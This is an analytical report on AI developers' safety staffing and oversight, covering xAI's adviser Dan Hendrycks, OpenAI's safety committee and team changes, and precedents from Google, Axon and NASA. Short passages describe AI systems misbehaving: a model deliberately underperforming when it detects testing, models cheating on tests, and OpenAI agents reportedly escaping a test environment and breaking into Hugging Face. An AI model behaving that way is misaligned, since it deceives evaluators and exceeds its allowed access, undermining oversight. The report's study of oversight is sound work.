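xAI's position below OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind survives all of this. Its own count of four is far below even the lowest estimate for OpenAI, and its share without the labelers, about 1%, is well below the four-company average. The comparison with Meta is less secure. Meta's estimated five and xAI's three or four are too close to rank, given how rough the estimate for Meta is. As a share of all employees, Meta would even come out far behind xAI, because Meta employs tens of thousands of people, most of whom have nothing to do with training AI models. That result is useless for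 judging safety, but somebody who wanted to defend xAI could quote it.

Trends also depend on how safety staff are defined. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The staff working on its dangers were only part of OpenAI's safety staff, so the company could have lost half of them and still reported a growing safety staff total that year if it hired enough people to work on fraud and abuse.

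One way around the secrecy about staff is to count publications. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* takes 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and uses a language model to judge from each title whether the work concerns safety. Anyone can repeat this count, but it covers only what companies choose to publish. A developer that publishes its safety research and keeps its other research secret will seem more focused on safety than it is, and an evaluator who writes only internal reports won't be counted at all. The method also needs a well-organized collection of publications, which the post found only at these three companies, so it doesn't help with the developers about which least is known.

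### Comparison table

In the table below, "stated" means the company gave the number itself, "reported" means it comes from the press or a columnist, and "estimated" means an outsider worked it out from public material. "Unknown" means none of the surveys and tallies described above contains a count. The rows shouldn't be added up or ranked without checking the third column.

| Developer | Safety staff | Kinds of work counted | Date | Basis |
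|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 | Full-time safety roles, not defined | March 2026 | Reported: Mentat, after Olson |
| OpenAI | 15, plus 10 | Technical safety research, plus governance | September 2025 | Estimated: *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| Anthropic | 40 | Technical safety research | September 2025 | Estimated: same post |
| Google DeepMind | 30, plus 10 | Technical safety research, plus governance | September 2025 | Estimated: same post |
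| Anthropic and Google DeepMind together | About 170 | Full-time safety roles, not defined | March 2026 | Estimated: what remains of Olson's total |
| xAI | 3, plus 1 | Research and safeguards, plus product safety | Mid-2025 | Stated: Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | Preventing major harms | Most of 2025 | Reported: Siddiqui and colleagues |
| Meta | 5 | Technical safety research | September 2025 | Estimated: same post as for Anthropic |
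| Z.ai | "10+" | Product safety | Mid-2026 | Stated: Future of Life Institute |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral | Unknown | None | Mid-2026 | No answer to the institute's survey |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Moonshot | Unknown | None | Mid-2026 | Not among the nine companies in the institute's index |
| Smaller laboratories, such as Thinking Machines | Unknown | None | Mid-2026 | Not among the nine companies in the institute's index |

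The table has no reliable number for xAI after 2025. Even a perfect count of safety staff could be misleading for the smaller laboratories, because almost everyone in a company of 30 people has a mixed role. Such a company might have nobody whose main job is safety and still test its models properly. An assessor would do better to ask who ran each test and how long it took.

### Why unknown does not mean none

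The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu as having submitted answers to the mid-2025 survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not respond. Counting each missing answer as zero safety staff would wrongly suggest that xAI, with four people, took safety more seriously than Anthropic.

Zhipu's refusal to describe its teams that summer almost certainly concealed some staff too, given the number it reported five months later.

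Some companies are reluctant to fill in forms. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on how much they disclose, asked companies to submit a report, but researchers ended up gathering the information themselves for six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Anthropic is on this list even though it has several safety teams. Four of the six also ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, so an assessor can infer little about their safety staffing in particular from their silence.

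Not answering the survey can hurt a company's grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that the institute's seven outside reviewers graded companies largely on public policies, research, reporting and disclosures, and used the survey as a supplement. If a company has little public material and also doesn't answer the survey, the reviewers have hardly any basis for giving it credit.

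To write that a developer has no safety staff, an assessor needs positive evidence, such as several former employees who would have known the team and agree that it is gone. Without such evidence, the entry should stay "unknown". A customer or investor can press the developer for an answer by sending it the institute's question, asking for the number of technical employees on the same date, and delaying the purchase or investment until the developer provides the numbers.

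## Judging what an outside safety adviser can oversee

A fair count of a developer's safety staff lists outside advisers separately, with their hours. Dan Hendrycks became xAI's safety adviser in 2023, but neither he nor the company appears to have published his hours. Much else about the role is unclear, because the title could describe someone who reads every test result before a release or someone who discusses extinction risk with Elon Musk twice a year.

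### What to ask about an adviser's role

The time an adviser has limits what they can oversee. An adviser who gives a developer four hours a week works about 200 hours a year, a tenth of a full-time job. That is enough time to read the results for a few major models, question the people who ran the tests and comment on a draft safety framework, but not to run the tests themselves. Three full days just before a release decision may be more useful than a monthly call all year.

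Without access to models and test results, an adviser must rely on what the company says. An adviser with good access can use the unreleased model, with and without its safeguards, and read the full results, including those from tests that went badly. With poor access, the adviser sees slides from the team that wants to release the model. An assessor can ask when the adviser first saw a particular model's results and compare that date with the release date.

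An adviser who reports to the head of research depends on the person whose work they may need to criticize. Reporting to the chief executive is usually better, and reporting to the board is better still if the chief executive is the one in a hurry. But reporting to the board may add little if a founder controls the votes and can replace the directors.

Most advisers have no authority to stop a developer's work. That isn't wrong in itself, but it means the developer can't present the adviser as a check on its decisions. If a developer says its adviser can block something, it should put that power in writing and specify whether it covers training, internal use or release.

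An adviser who can't stop a release can still resign or complain in public. Confidentiality agreements often limit public complaints, and some secrecy is reasonable, for instance about unfixed security flaws. The agreement should at least leave the adviser free to say publicly that they warned the developer about a problem and the developer went ahead.

An adviser's pay is the most visible conflict of interest, but not always the most important. Shares in a supplier, a research partnership or friendship with a powerful person can also make an adviser reluctant to cause trouble. Working unpaid has a drawback too, because the company wastes no money if it doesn't ask for the adviser's advice.

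The last question is what happened when the company refused the adviser's advice. A good answer gives an example in which the company explained its reason in writing and someone above the chief executive received a copy. If the company has never refused advice, the adviser may have great influence, or may suggest only things that nobody minds.

Most of these questions have a counterpart in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier. They divide the design of such a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. The possible responsibilities include advising the directors, overseeing model releases and hearing from whistleblowers. They wrote for companies that want to set up a board, so they describe options and trade-offs rather than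 set a minimum standard. They also couldn't show statistically which designs reduce harm, because few AI companies have ever had such a board.

A company can easily describe a single adviser's departure as a personal decision, but when most of a board resigns, people outside the company notice and ask why.

### Hendrycks's role at xAI

Only some of the terms of Hendrycks's appointment are public. Peters and Roth (2023) reported the appointment in The Verge that July, in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*, and he soon told TIME that he took a token salary and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest. In April 2025 a biography for a Singapore government conference on AI, SCAI (2025), gave the same terms and added that he held the role "independently". That probably means he was not an xAI employee, but it doesn't show whether he could see or stop anything at the company.

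xAI's safety adviser could hardly have given the company more than a small part of his week. He also ran the Center for AI Safety, which had more than a dozen employees in 2023, while doing research and briefing policymakers. In November 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI as well, which labels data for other companies' models. Still, a small part of his week may have been enough for the kind of advice he gave xAI.

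There is little evidence about his access. In July 2025 he said publicly that xAI had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, so he knew something about its testing. He may have read the results, or someone at the company may only have told him that the tests took place.

Hendrycks seems to have had direct access to Musk, which few safety staff have. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, described him as close to Musk and wrote that he had advised Musk on AI safety since xAI's founding. At their first meeting, late in the interview process, Hendrycks brought up competition between developers, which he considers the largest risk factor. He told TIME that Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race". It is hard to find that warning in Musk's "velocity and acceleration" speech of February 2026, though Musk may have seen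 no contradiction.

Hendrycks's influence is easier to see in xAI's choice of tests. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, the company planned to use two that his center had developed with Scale AI and others. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test for knowledge that would help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. MASK tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. WMDP is free and well known, so an engineer could have picked it without his help. MASK was only a few months old and more specific to the center's work, so it is more likely that he or a colleague helped choose it. But xAI set its limit for MASK at a dishonesty rate of 50%, and a safety adviser would presumably have preferred a stricter one.

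Two other episodes suggest influence but don't establish it. Hendrycks played a large part in drafting SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for advanced AI, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Musk publicly supported the bill the month before, when much of the industry was fighting it, but he had been calling for AI regulation for years and might have supported it anyway. Hendrycks also told The New York Times that a conversation with Musk had prompted Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge that his center built with Scale AI. In that case Musk influenced Hendrycks, and the result was a test of capability. xAI later advertised Grok 4 with its score on the exam.

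No public document gives xAI's safety adviser stop authority, and none of his known statements suggest he had it. It also isn't public whether xAI ever refused his advice or, if it did, how he responded.

His freedom to speak is harder to judge, because he said a lot publicly while he was an adviser, much of it about other companies. In September 2026, *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) accused utilitarians at AI companies of being willing to risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs. The essay's keywords include Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind but not xAI. Keywords are thin evidence, and he may have left out xAI only because he knew of no such utilitarians there. Still, an adviser's criticism of a company's competitors is weak evidence that he is free to criticize the company.

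A better sign of Hendrycks's independence is that he worked with Devin Kim, the president of his own organization, who sued xAI over safety in June 2026. If Hendrycks was still advising xAI then, he did so for some months while the suit was under way. An adviser anxious to please Musk would have avoided that position, and it can't have improved Hendrycks's access.

The token salary removed only one kind of conflict of interest. While Hendrycks was working on SB 1047, he had a stake in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing AI models. Critics said he stood to gain because the bill would have made companies use such tools. According to Goldman, he responded by promising to sell his stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Scale AI paid him $12 a year, but it had already spent a year doing research with his center, and that partnership was worth far more to the center than the $12. If he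 was still advising Scale in June 2025, he was advising a company in which Meta, one of xAI's rivals, had just bought a 49% stake.

He probably gave up the xAI role on November 18, 2026, hours before the New York panel that Constantin covered. No earlier end date is known.

### The dispute over his appointment

Some people in the AI safety field objected as soon as xAI published Hendrycks's name in 2023. They were worried mostly about his center, whose name and widely reported statement on extinction had made it seem to represent the whole field. Many academics and activists then argued that talk of extinction served the big AI companies by distracting the public from harm the companies were already doing. The objectors thought this accusation would be easier to believe if the center's director advised one of those companies, even if the connection never affected his judgment. They asked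 why he couldn't have advised xAI privately or suggested somebody less prominent.

The worry about neutrality had some basis. The heading of the SCAI biography lists Hendrycks as "AI Safety Advisor, xAI", and only the text below it mentions his center. A policymaker who glanced at the program would have thought he represented xAI.

The other complaint was that Hendrycks's name would give xAI credibility it hadn't earned. In 2023 Musk said he planned to build an AI so curious about the universe that it would want to keep humanity around. The critics found this unconvincing and wondered whether Hendrycks had endorsed it. His name did give xAI credibility with at least some people. In an online argument that year, someone cited his role as a reason to count xAI among the safety-conscious developers. Another participant replied that Musk might remove or sideline him just when safety mattered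 most.

Hendrycks stood by his warning about competition, but he expected Musk to build a leading AI company with or without him. The case for advising is strongest at a company like xAI, where one man decides nearly everything. A junior researcher there might spend months trying to get a test scheduled, while an adviser who could reach Musk might do it with a phone call. On this view, Hendrycks was more useful as an adviser than a fourth member of the safety team would have been.

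An adviser who works through Musk can be effective only if Musk agrees with the advice and the staff do what he tells them. If Kim's allegations about Jimmy Ba are true, the adviser could have persuaded Musk every time and still changed very little. If Musk himself wanted a "more unhinged" Grok, he may not have accepted the advice. Even when a founder is willing, access to him is useful only if someone below him does the work and reports back on whether it got done.

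It would be unfair to blame Hendrycks for everything that went wrong with Grok. When the chatbot posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, some people asked how a company with a safety adviser like him could have released it. Others replied that offensive posts have little to do with the risk of extinction, which depends much more on how capable a model is. Hendrycks may well have agreed and spent his few advisory hours on the risks from weapons and loss of control.

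The public record doesn't justify calling Hendrycks a nominal adviser, because he could reach Musk and probably affected which tests xAI planned to run. There is even less support for counting him as oversight, since nobody has shown that he regularly saw results before a release or could hold back a release. An assessor should give xAI some credit for seeking good advice, but no credit for having an independent check.

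### The 2026 statement against Anthropic

On the day of the New York panel, Hendrycks's center published a statement calling Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI, "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public while it races to build AI that improves itself. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day.

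The timing suggests that Hendrycks gave up his advisory roles because of the statement, or because he was about to call for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, as he did on the panel, though he may have had other reasons. The center can't have gathered the signatures in a few hours, so it must have prepared the attack on Anthropic while he was still advising some AI companies, probably including xAI.

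The center also somewhat understated its role at first. The Center for AI Safety (2026) wrote in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, that it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing the statement. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the center had led the statement. Constantin (2026) also named the center as the organizer in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

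All this gave the critics of 2023 grounds to renew their argument about xAI. The signatories even included Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder whom Hendrycks had emailed before getting the job, although by 2026 Babuschkin was running a different company, River AI. Yet the argument doesn't seem to have resurfaced prominently. The organizers wrote that they had singled out Anthropic because, although its rivals were in the same race, only Anthropic portrayed itself as a safety company.

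The center probably wasn't doing Musk a favor. Its president was suing Musk's companies, and the signatories included Max Tegmark, who founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute, which had given xAI a failing grade four months earlier. But readers could have judged this for themselves if the center had stated, next to the text, which of Anthropic's competitors its director had been advising and until when.

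### A part-time committee with formal power

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with chief executive Sam Altman as a member, so at first he was helping to oversee himself. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Kolter and the other members at the time, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, were all OpenAI directors with careers outside the company.

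In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also get regular reports on testing of current and future models and on monitoring after release. It could, with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with a safety concern.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, it agreed that the committee could demand safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would have allowed the release. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but may attend the corporation's board meetings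 only as an observer. OpenAI would find it hard to remove these powers quietly, since a state official holds a copy of the agreement.

This gives the committee real authority to stop releases. Its control over training, and over what OpenAI's own staff do with a model before its public release, is less clear from the wording.

Outsiders can't tell how, or whether, the committee uses its power. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter said the committee could ask for delays until certain measures were in place, but declined to say whether it had, because its proceedings are confidential. Hendrycks, unlike Kolter, had no known power, but he may have been freer to talk.

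Kolter also has an outside interest as a cofounder of Gray Swan, the auditing company in which Hendrycks had invested. OpenAI has used Gray Swan's public contest for breaking models' safeguards to test at least one model, o3-mini. The amounts involved may be trivial next to OpenAI's budget. The overlap mostly shows that few people have the expertise for this kind of oversight, and that they tend to know one another and own companies in the same field.

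Formal power also depends on other people's support. OpenAI's directors used their authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and most of those directors left the board. Anyone on a safety committee who considers blocking an important release will remember this.

Even a committee unafraid to block releases needs people to prepare its information. At OpenAI, evaluators and the Safety Advisory Group do this. If Musk had given Hendrycks the same power over releases in 2025, Hendrycks would have had at most three safety researchers to advise him on when to use it. He could have blocked every release for lack of evidence, but Musk probably wouldn't have tolerated that for long.

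### Google's council and Axon's board

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted nine days. The company announced it on March 26, 2019, with eight members from universities, business and politics. They were to discuss hard cases under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition, but would have had no say over any product. Google planned four meetings that year and a public report on the discussions.

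One member withdrew within days. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

Schuett and his coauthors count Google's AI ethics council among the failures that show how hard it is to design an ethics board. The choice of members was the immediate cause, but better members wouldn't have fixed its other problems. Eight people meeting four times a year to cover all of Google's work on AI could have examined very few products closely. They might have written a thoughtful report, but Google could have ignored it without consequence.

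Axon's ethics board did much better for a while. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and most of the body cameras that American police wear, set up the board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed to leave it off. The company had other reasons to listen, because the technology was still unreliable and its use by police was becoming unpopular. So a board without the power to stop a product can still change it, at least when the company has such reasons.

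In the spring of 2022, Axon's AI ethics board voted eight to four against a small trial of Taser-armed drones for the police. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, a much bigger step than the trial the board had just rejected. Board members had pleaded with the company before the announcement to hold back. Nine of the twelve resigned within days and published their reasons, and Axon paused the project.

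The resignations led Axon to pause the project, which the board's vote had not done. They worked because the members could speak freely and because nine of them left, several well known in law or technology. Hendrycks could have resigned from xAI and publicly explained why at any time, if his contract allowed it, but only one person would have left. Members can also resign only once, so after June 2022 few remained on Axon's board to object if the company restarted the project.

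Axon's management seems to have had no duty to wait for the board's opinion before announcing a product. A rule requiring it to wait would have been a small burden and might have prevented the episode, even without giving the board a veto. A new adviser should ask for such a rule in the contract.

The table below compares all four arrangements on the same questions. "Not public" means that no reliable statement of the terms is available, so the actual terms could be better or worse than the entry suggests.

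| Test | Hendrycks at xAI, from 2023 | OpenAI's committee, from September 2024 | Google's council, 2019 | Axon's board, 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Not public; a small part of his week at most | Not public; members have other jobs | Four meetings planned, none held | Not public; part-time |
| Access to models and results | Not public; he knew that xAI had tested Grok 4 | Briefings before major releases and regular test reports | None before it closed | Reviewed some products in advance; short notice of the school drone |
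| Reports to | Apparently Musk | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Google's management | Axon's management |
| Stop authority | No sign of any | Yes, over releases | None | None |
| Freedom to speak publicly | Often criticized other developers; contract not public | Proceedings are confidential | Members could share general lessons | Published its advice and its reasons for resigning |
| Pay and other interests | $1 a year and no equity; ties to Scale AI and Gray Swan | Pay not public; the chair cofounded Gray Swan | Not public | Not public |
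| When the company refuses advice | Not public | The committee can order a halt; whether it ever has is confidential | Never came up | Nine of twelve resigned, and Axon paused the project |

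## Deciding whether safety work spread across teams can replace a separate team

A developer without a safety team can argue that the people who build its models handle safety as part of their work, instead of pointing to an outside adviser. Elon Musk gave this answer for xAI in February 2026, and OpenAI used a milder version of it in July, when it put its safety teams under an executive who is also responsible for research. The argument is quite good for some kinds of safety work but much weaker for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

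### The case for spreading the work

People who build a system usually know its faults best. An engineer who has spent three months training a model knows which data were bad and which tests the model learned to cheat on. An evaluator who receives the finished model has to rediscover this or ask the engineer. Many of the best repairs also happen during training, so by the time a separate team has written up a problem, it may be too late to fix it easily.

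Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, relied mainly on this point about timing. He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* reports his explanation that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". If a developer releases a model every few weeks, a separate team that needs three weeks for its review will either delay releases or, more likely, get less time.

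Other staff can also ignore a separate team or deny it resources. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although the company had promised it 20%, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark Goldman quoted that August. A separate team may even make the rest of the company less careful, because other staff can assume that safety is someone else's job.

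The best precedent for dispersed safety work is probably the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which has run reactors on submarines and ships since the 1950s without a reactor accident. In 2003 its director, Admiral Frank Bowman, told a congressional committee that safety there was everyone's responsibility and did not belong to a segregated safety department. But the program was itself a strict technical authority that checked submarine captains, with its own laboratories and the final say on reactor safety throughout the fleet. Its director serves for eight years, longer than most of the officers who might press him to move faster.

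Employees who don't work on safety can still care about it. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions a petition called Pacing the Frontier that 394 OpenAI employees signed. Olson counted about 200 safety staff at OpenAI in March, so unless that number had doubled, many of the signers had other jobs. But signing a petition takes much less effort than testing a model.

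### Musk's version

Musk went further than Chen. Two former employees had just told The Verge that xAI's safety work was more or less dead. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, by the blogger thezvi, Musk replied that safety teams are powerless and fake and serve only to reassure outsiders, while "everyone's job is safety" at xAI. An article reposted by the crypto exchange MEXC paraphrases him as saying that his other companies, Tesla and SpaceX, don't have massive, independent safety departments either, and that their products are safe anyway.

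Leike's experience suggests that Musk has a point about powerless teams. But Musk controlled xAI, so he could have given its safety team power if it had none.

The comparison with cars and rockets doesn't support Musk's argument much either. NASA spent years reviewing SpaceX's Dragon capsule before certifying it to carry astronauts, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses the company's launches, and the government publishes its crash-test results for Teslas. SpaceX also has a vice president for build and flight reliability, a job that William Gerstenmaier, NASA's former head of human spaceflight, took over in 2021. In February 2026, no comparable agency had to approve a new version of Grok, and Musk named nobody at xAI with a job like Gerstenmaier's.

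As thezvi pointed out, he also didn't address the claim that engineers pushed their changes straight into the live product. That claim most needed an answer. If safety is everyone's job, someone other than the engineer who wrote a change should at least look at it before millions of people use it.

### What can go wrong

Suppose a cybersecurity team finds that a new model falls slightly short of the danger threshold for hacking. Meanwhile, an alignment team in another part of the company finds that the model sometimes deliberately does worse when it detects signs that it is being tested. Neither finding would stop a release by itself, but together they mean that nobody knows how well the model can hack. Members of a single safety team would probably hear about each other's results in casual conversation, but when the work is spread across teams, someone has to make sure that each team's results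 reach the others.

OpenAI had a similar failure in the summer of 2026, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who responded to an early security incident on July 5 did not know about warning signs that another team had seen in May. OpenAI merged safety and research only afterward, so the merger can't have caused the failure, and having a separate safety organization didn't prevent it.

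Mixed motives are harder to fix than poor communication. People who test their own work want it to pass, and the results of dangerous-capability evaluations are rarely clear enough to rule out wishful thinking. For example, an engineer who gets a worrying biology score two days before a launch can, without lying, decide that the test probably contained some faulty questions, which may be true, and put off checking until after the launch.

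### The three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies use a standard model called the "three lines of defense" to separate the people who take risks from those who check the risks. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, set out the model in a widely used 2013 paper.

The first line consists of the people whose work creates the risk. At a bank, they include the lender who approves a loan, and at an AI developer, the researchers who train a model and the engineers who put it into a product. These researchers and engineers have to control the risk every day, so they filter training data, teach the model to refuse dangerous requests and run their own quick tests.

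The second line sets rules for the first and checks whether it follows them. A bank's risk department limits how much the bank can lend to one customer and questions loans that look bad. An evaluator does second-line work by designing a biology test, running it on the exact model version the company plans to release, and disputing the researchers' explanation of a bad score. This takes nearly as much technical knowledge as building the model. The evaluator also shouldn't depend on the builders for promotion or computing time.

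Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two do their jobs, without retesting the model. Auditors might pick last spring's release and look for proof that the tests were run on the right version before launch, and that the results reached the person who made the launch decision. They report to the board because the executives may be part of the problem. Internal audit is still mostly a proposal for AI developers.

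Having all three lines does not guarantee effective oversight. In 2013, after several banking scandals, the British Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had given banks a false sense of security, and that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the standing to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue.

A safety team that can stop a launch is a strong second line. A team that can only advise is a weaker one, because someone who may prefer to launch can overrule it. If safety work is only spread across teams, it is all first line. Every developer needs a good first line, but in this arrangement nobody checks it.

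An outside adviser can make up for the lack of a second line only by regularly seeing test results before a release, and there is no evidence that Hendrycks did so at xAI. xAI's three-person safety team in 2025 also seems to have done mostly first-line work, such as building classifiers. If so, the company had hardly any second line even when it had a safety team.

The lines-of-defense model also helps settle part of the argument about dispersed safety work. Alignment training and safeguards against misuse belong mostly in the first line, and the people who do this work should probably sit close to those who build the AI models. Judging dangerous-capability evaluations and reviewing releases belong in the second line. A developer can divide this second-line work among subject experts, such as one for biology and another for hacking, as long as they don't report to the person who wants to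 launch.

### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

NASA had separate safety staff for its space shuttle program but still lost two shuttles. During the launch of Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked three times for images that might have shown the damage, but NASA's managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

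The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that NASA's organization and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The shuttle program funded the safety staff who were supposed to check it, and they couldn't do their own detailed analyses. They attended the meetings about the foam but asked few hard questions. Engineers there had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when normally managers would have had to show that it was safe.

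A similar inquiry had criticized NASA's safety staff after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA responded by creating a safety office at headquarters, which could easily have looked like a solution to outsiders, but it didn't give the office direct authority over the shuttle program's own safety staff.

The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended a separate technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule and with control over exceptions to the technical rules. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff. Musk could cite Columbia as an example of a safety department with too little power to be useful, but the board didn't recommend abolishing the department and making safety everyone's job.

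A structure like NASA's would be much too heavy for an AI developer with 200 engineers. But the company can still make sure that whoever is responsible for the launch date doesn't control the budget and computing power for safety tests. It can also require that person to show that a model is safe, so that a lone worried evaluator doesn't have to prove that it isn't.

### OpenAI's teams from 2024 to 2026

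OpenAI has closed or rearranged its safety teams so often that it shows fairly well what happens to safety work when a team disappears.

OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, after its co-leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, told Goldman that some remaining staff had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. He estimated that nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left, leaving about 16 of roughly 30 that August. So some of the work spread to other teams, but a lot of it probably stopped.

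Another team, AGI Readiness, advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI closed the team.

OpenAI had created a Mission Alignment team a month earlier under Joshua Achiam. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", a post he left in July. Mission Alignment was probably not a replacement for the superalignment team, although Gizmodo guessed that it was. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is different from testing models, so closing it probably had little effect on whether anyone checked a model before release.

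The Preparedness team, which ran the dangerous-capability evaluations, mattered more. Its head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and became an intern on an OpenAI health care team. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness to lead the technical work on its entire Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It filled the job early in 2026.

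OpenAI merged its safety teams with research in July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke as interim head, under Glaese. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) noted that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead once before in the previous two years.

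Agarwal left that month too, according to Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). If Agarwal was still chairing the Safety Advisory Group, the group and the safety teams lost their leaders in the same month. Axios also cited a Wired report that the reorganization of OpenAI's alignment teams was messy. Some of the summer's departures may have been unrelated to safety, since one of Axios's sources described the senior executives' exits as an overdue clearing-out of underperformers.

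*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, August 17, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety.

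OpenAI didn't dispute that it had divided the work by subject, so the two accounts differ mainly on whether the result is still a team. Constantin wrote that no single team now had a complete view of the work. However, Jain could have one if all the leads send their results and Jain has time to read them.

It is less clear whether OpenAI still has a head of preparedness. Its governance framework from May lists that job separately from the head of safety systems. Engadget reported in July that someone still held the job, but OpenAI didn't mention the role in its August denial. If the job no longer exists, Jain has taken on another person's full-time work on top of running the rest of safety.

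OpenAI still has people doing second-line work, but Glaese, who oversees them, also answers for research. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee provide some check above that level. Safety staff still have some influence after the merger, since OpenAI shelved a model in September after poor results in alignment tests. The danger is that they lose it gradually, because when an evaluator and a researcher disagree about a score, the first executive with authority over both now has a research program to run.

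### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit AI model evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

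A week later the three published their letter, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking a story to the press about models that would be harder to monitor. Korbak wrote on X that talking to METR had been his job, and that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR.

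Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it failed to do so. She said she had opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

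OpenAI responded on October 9 that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

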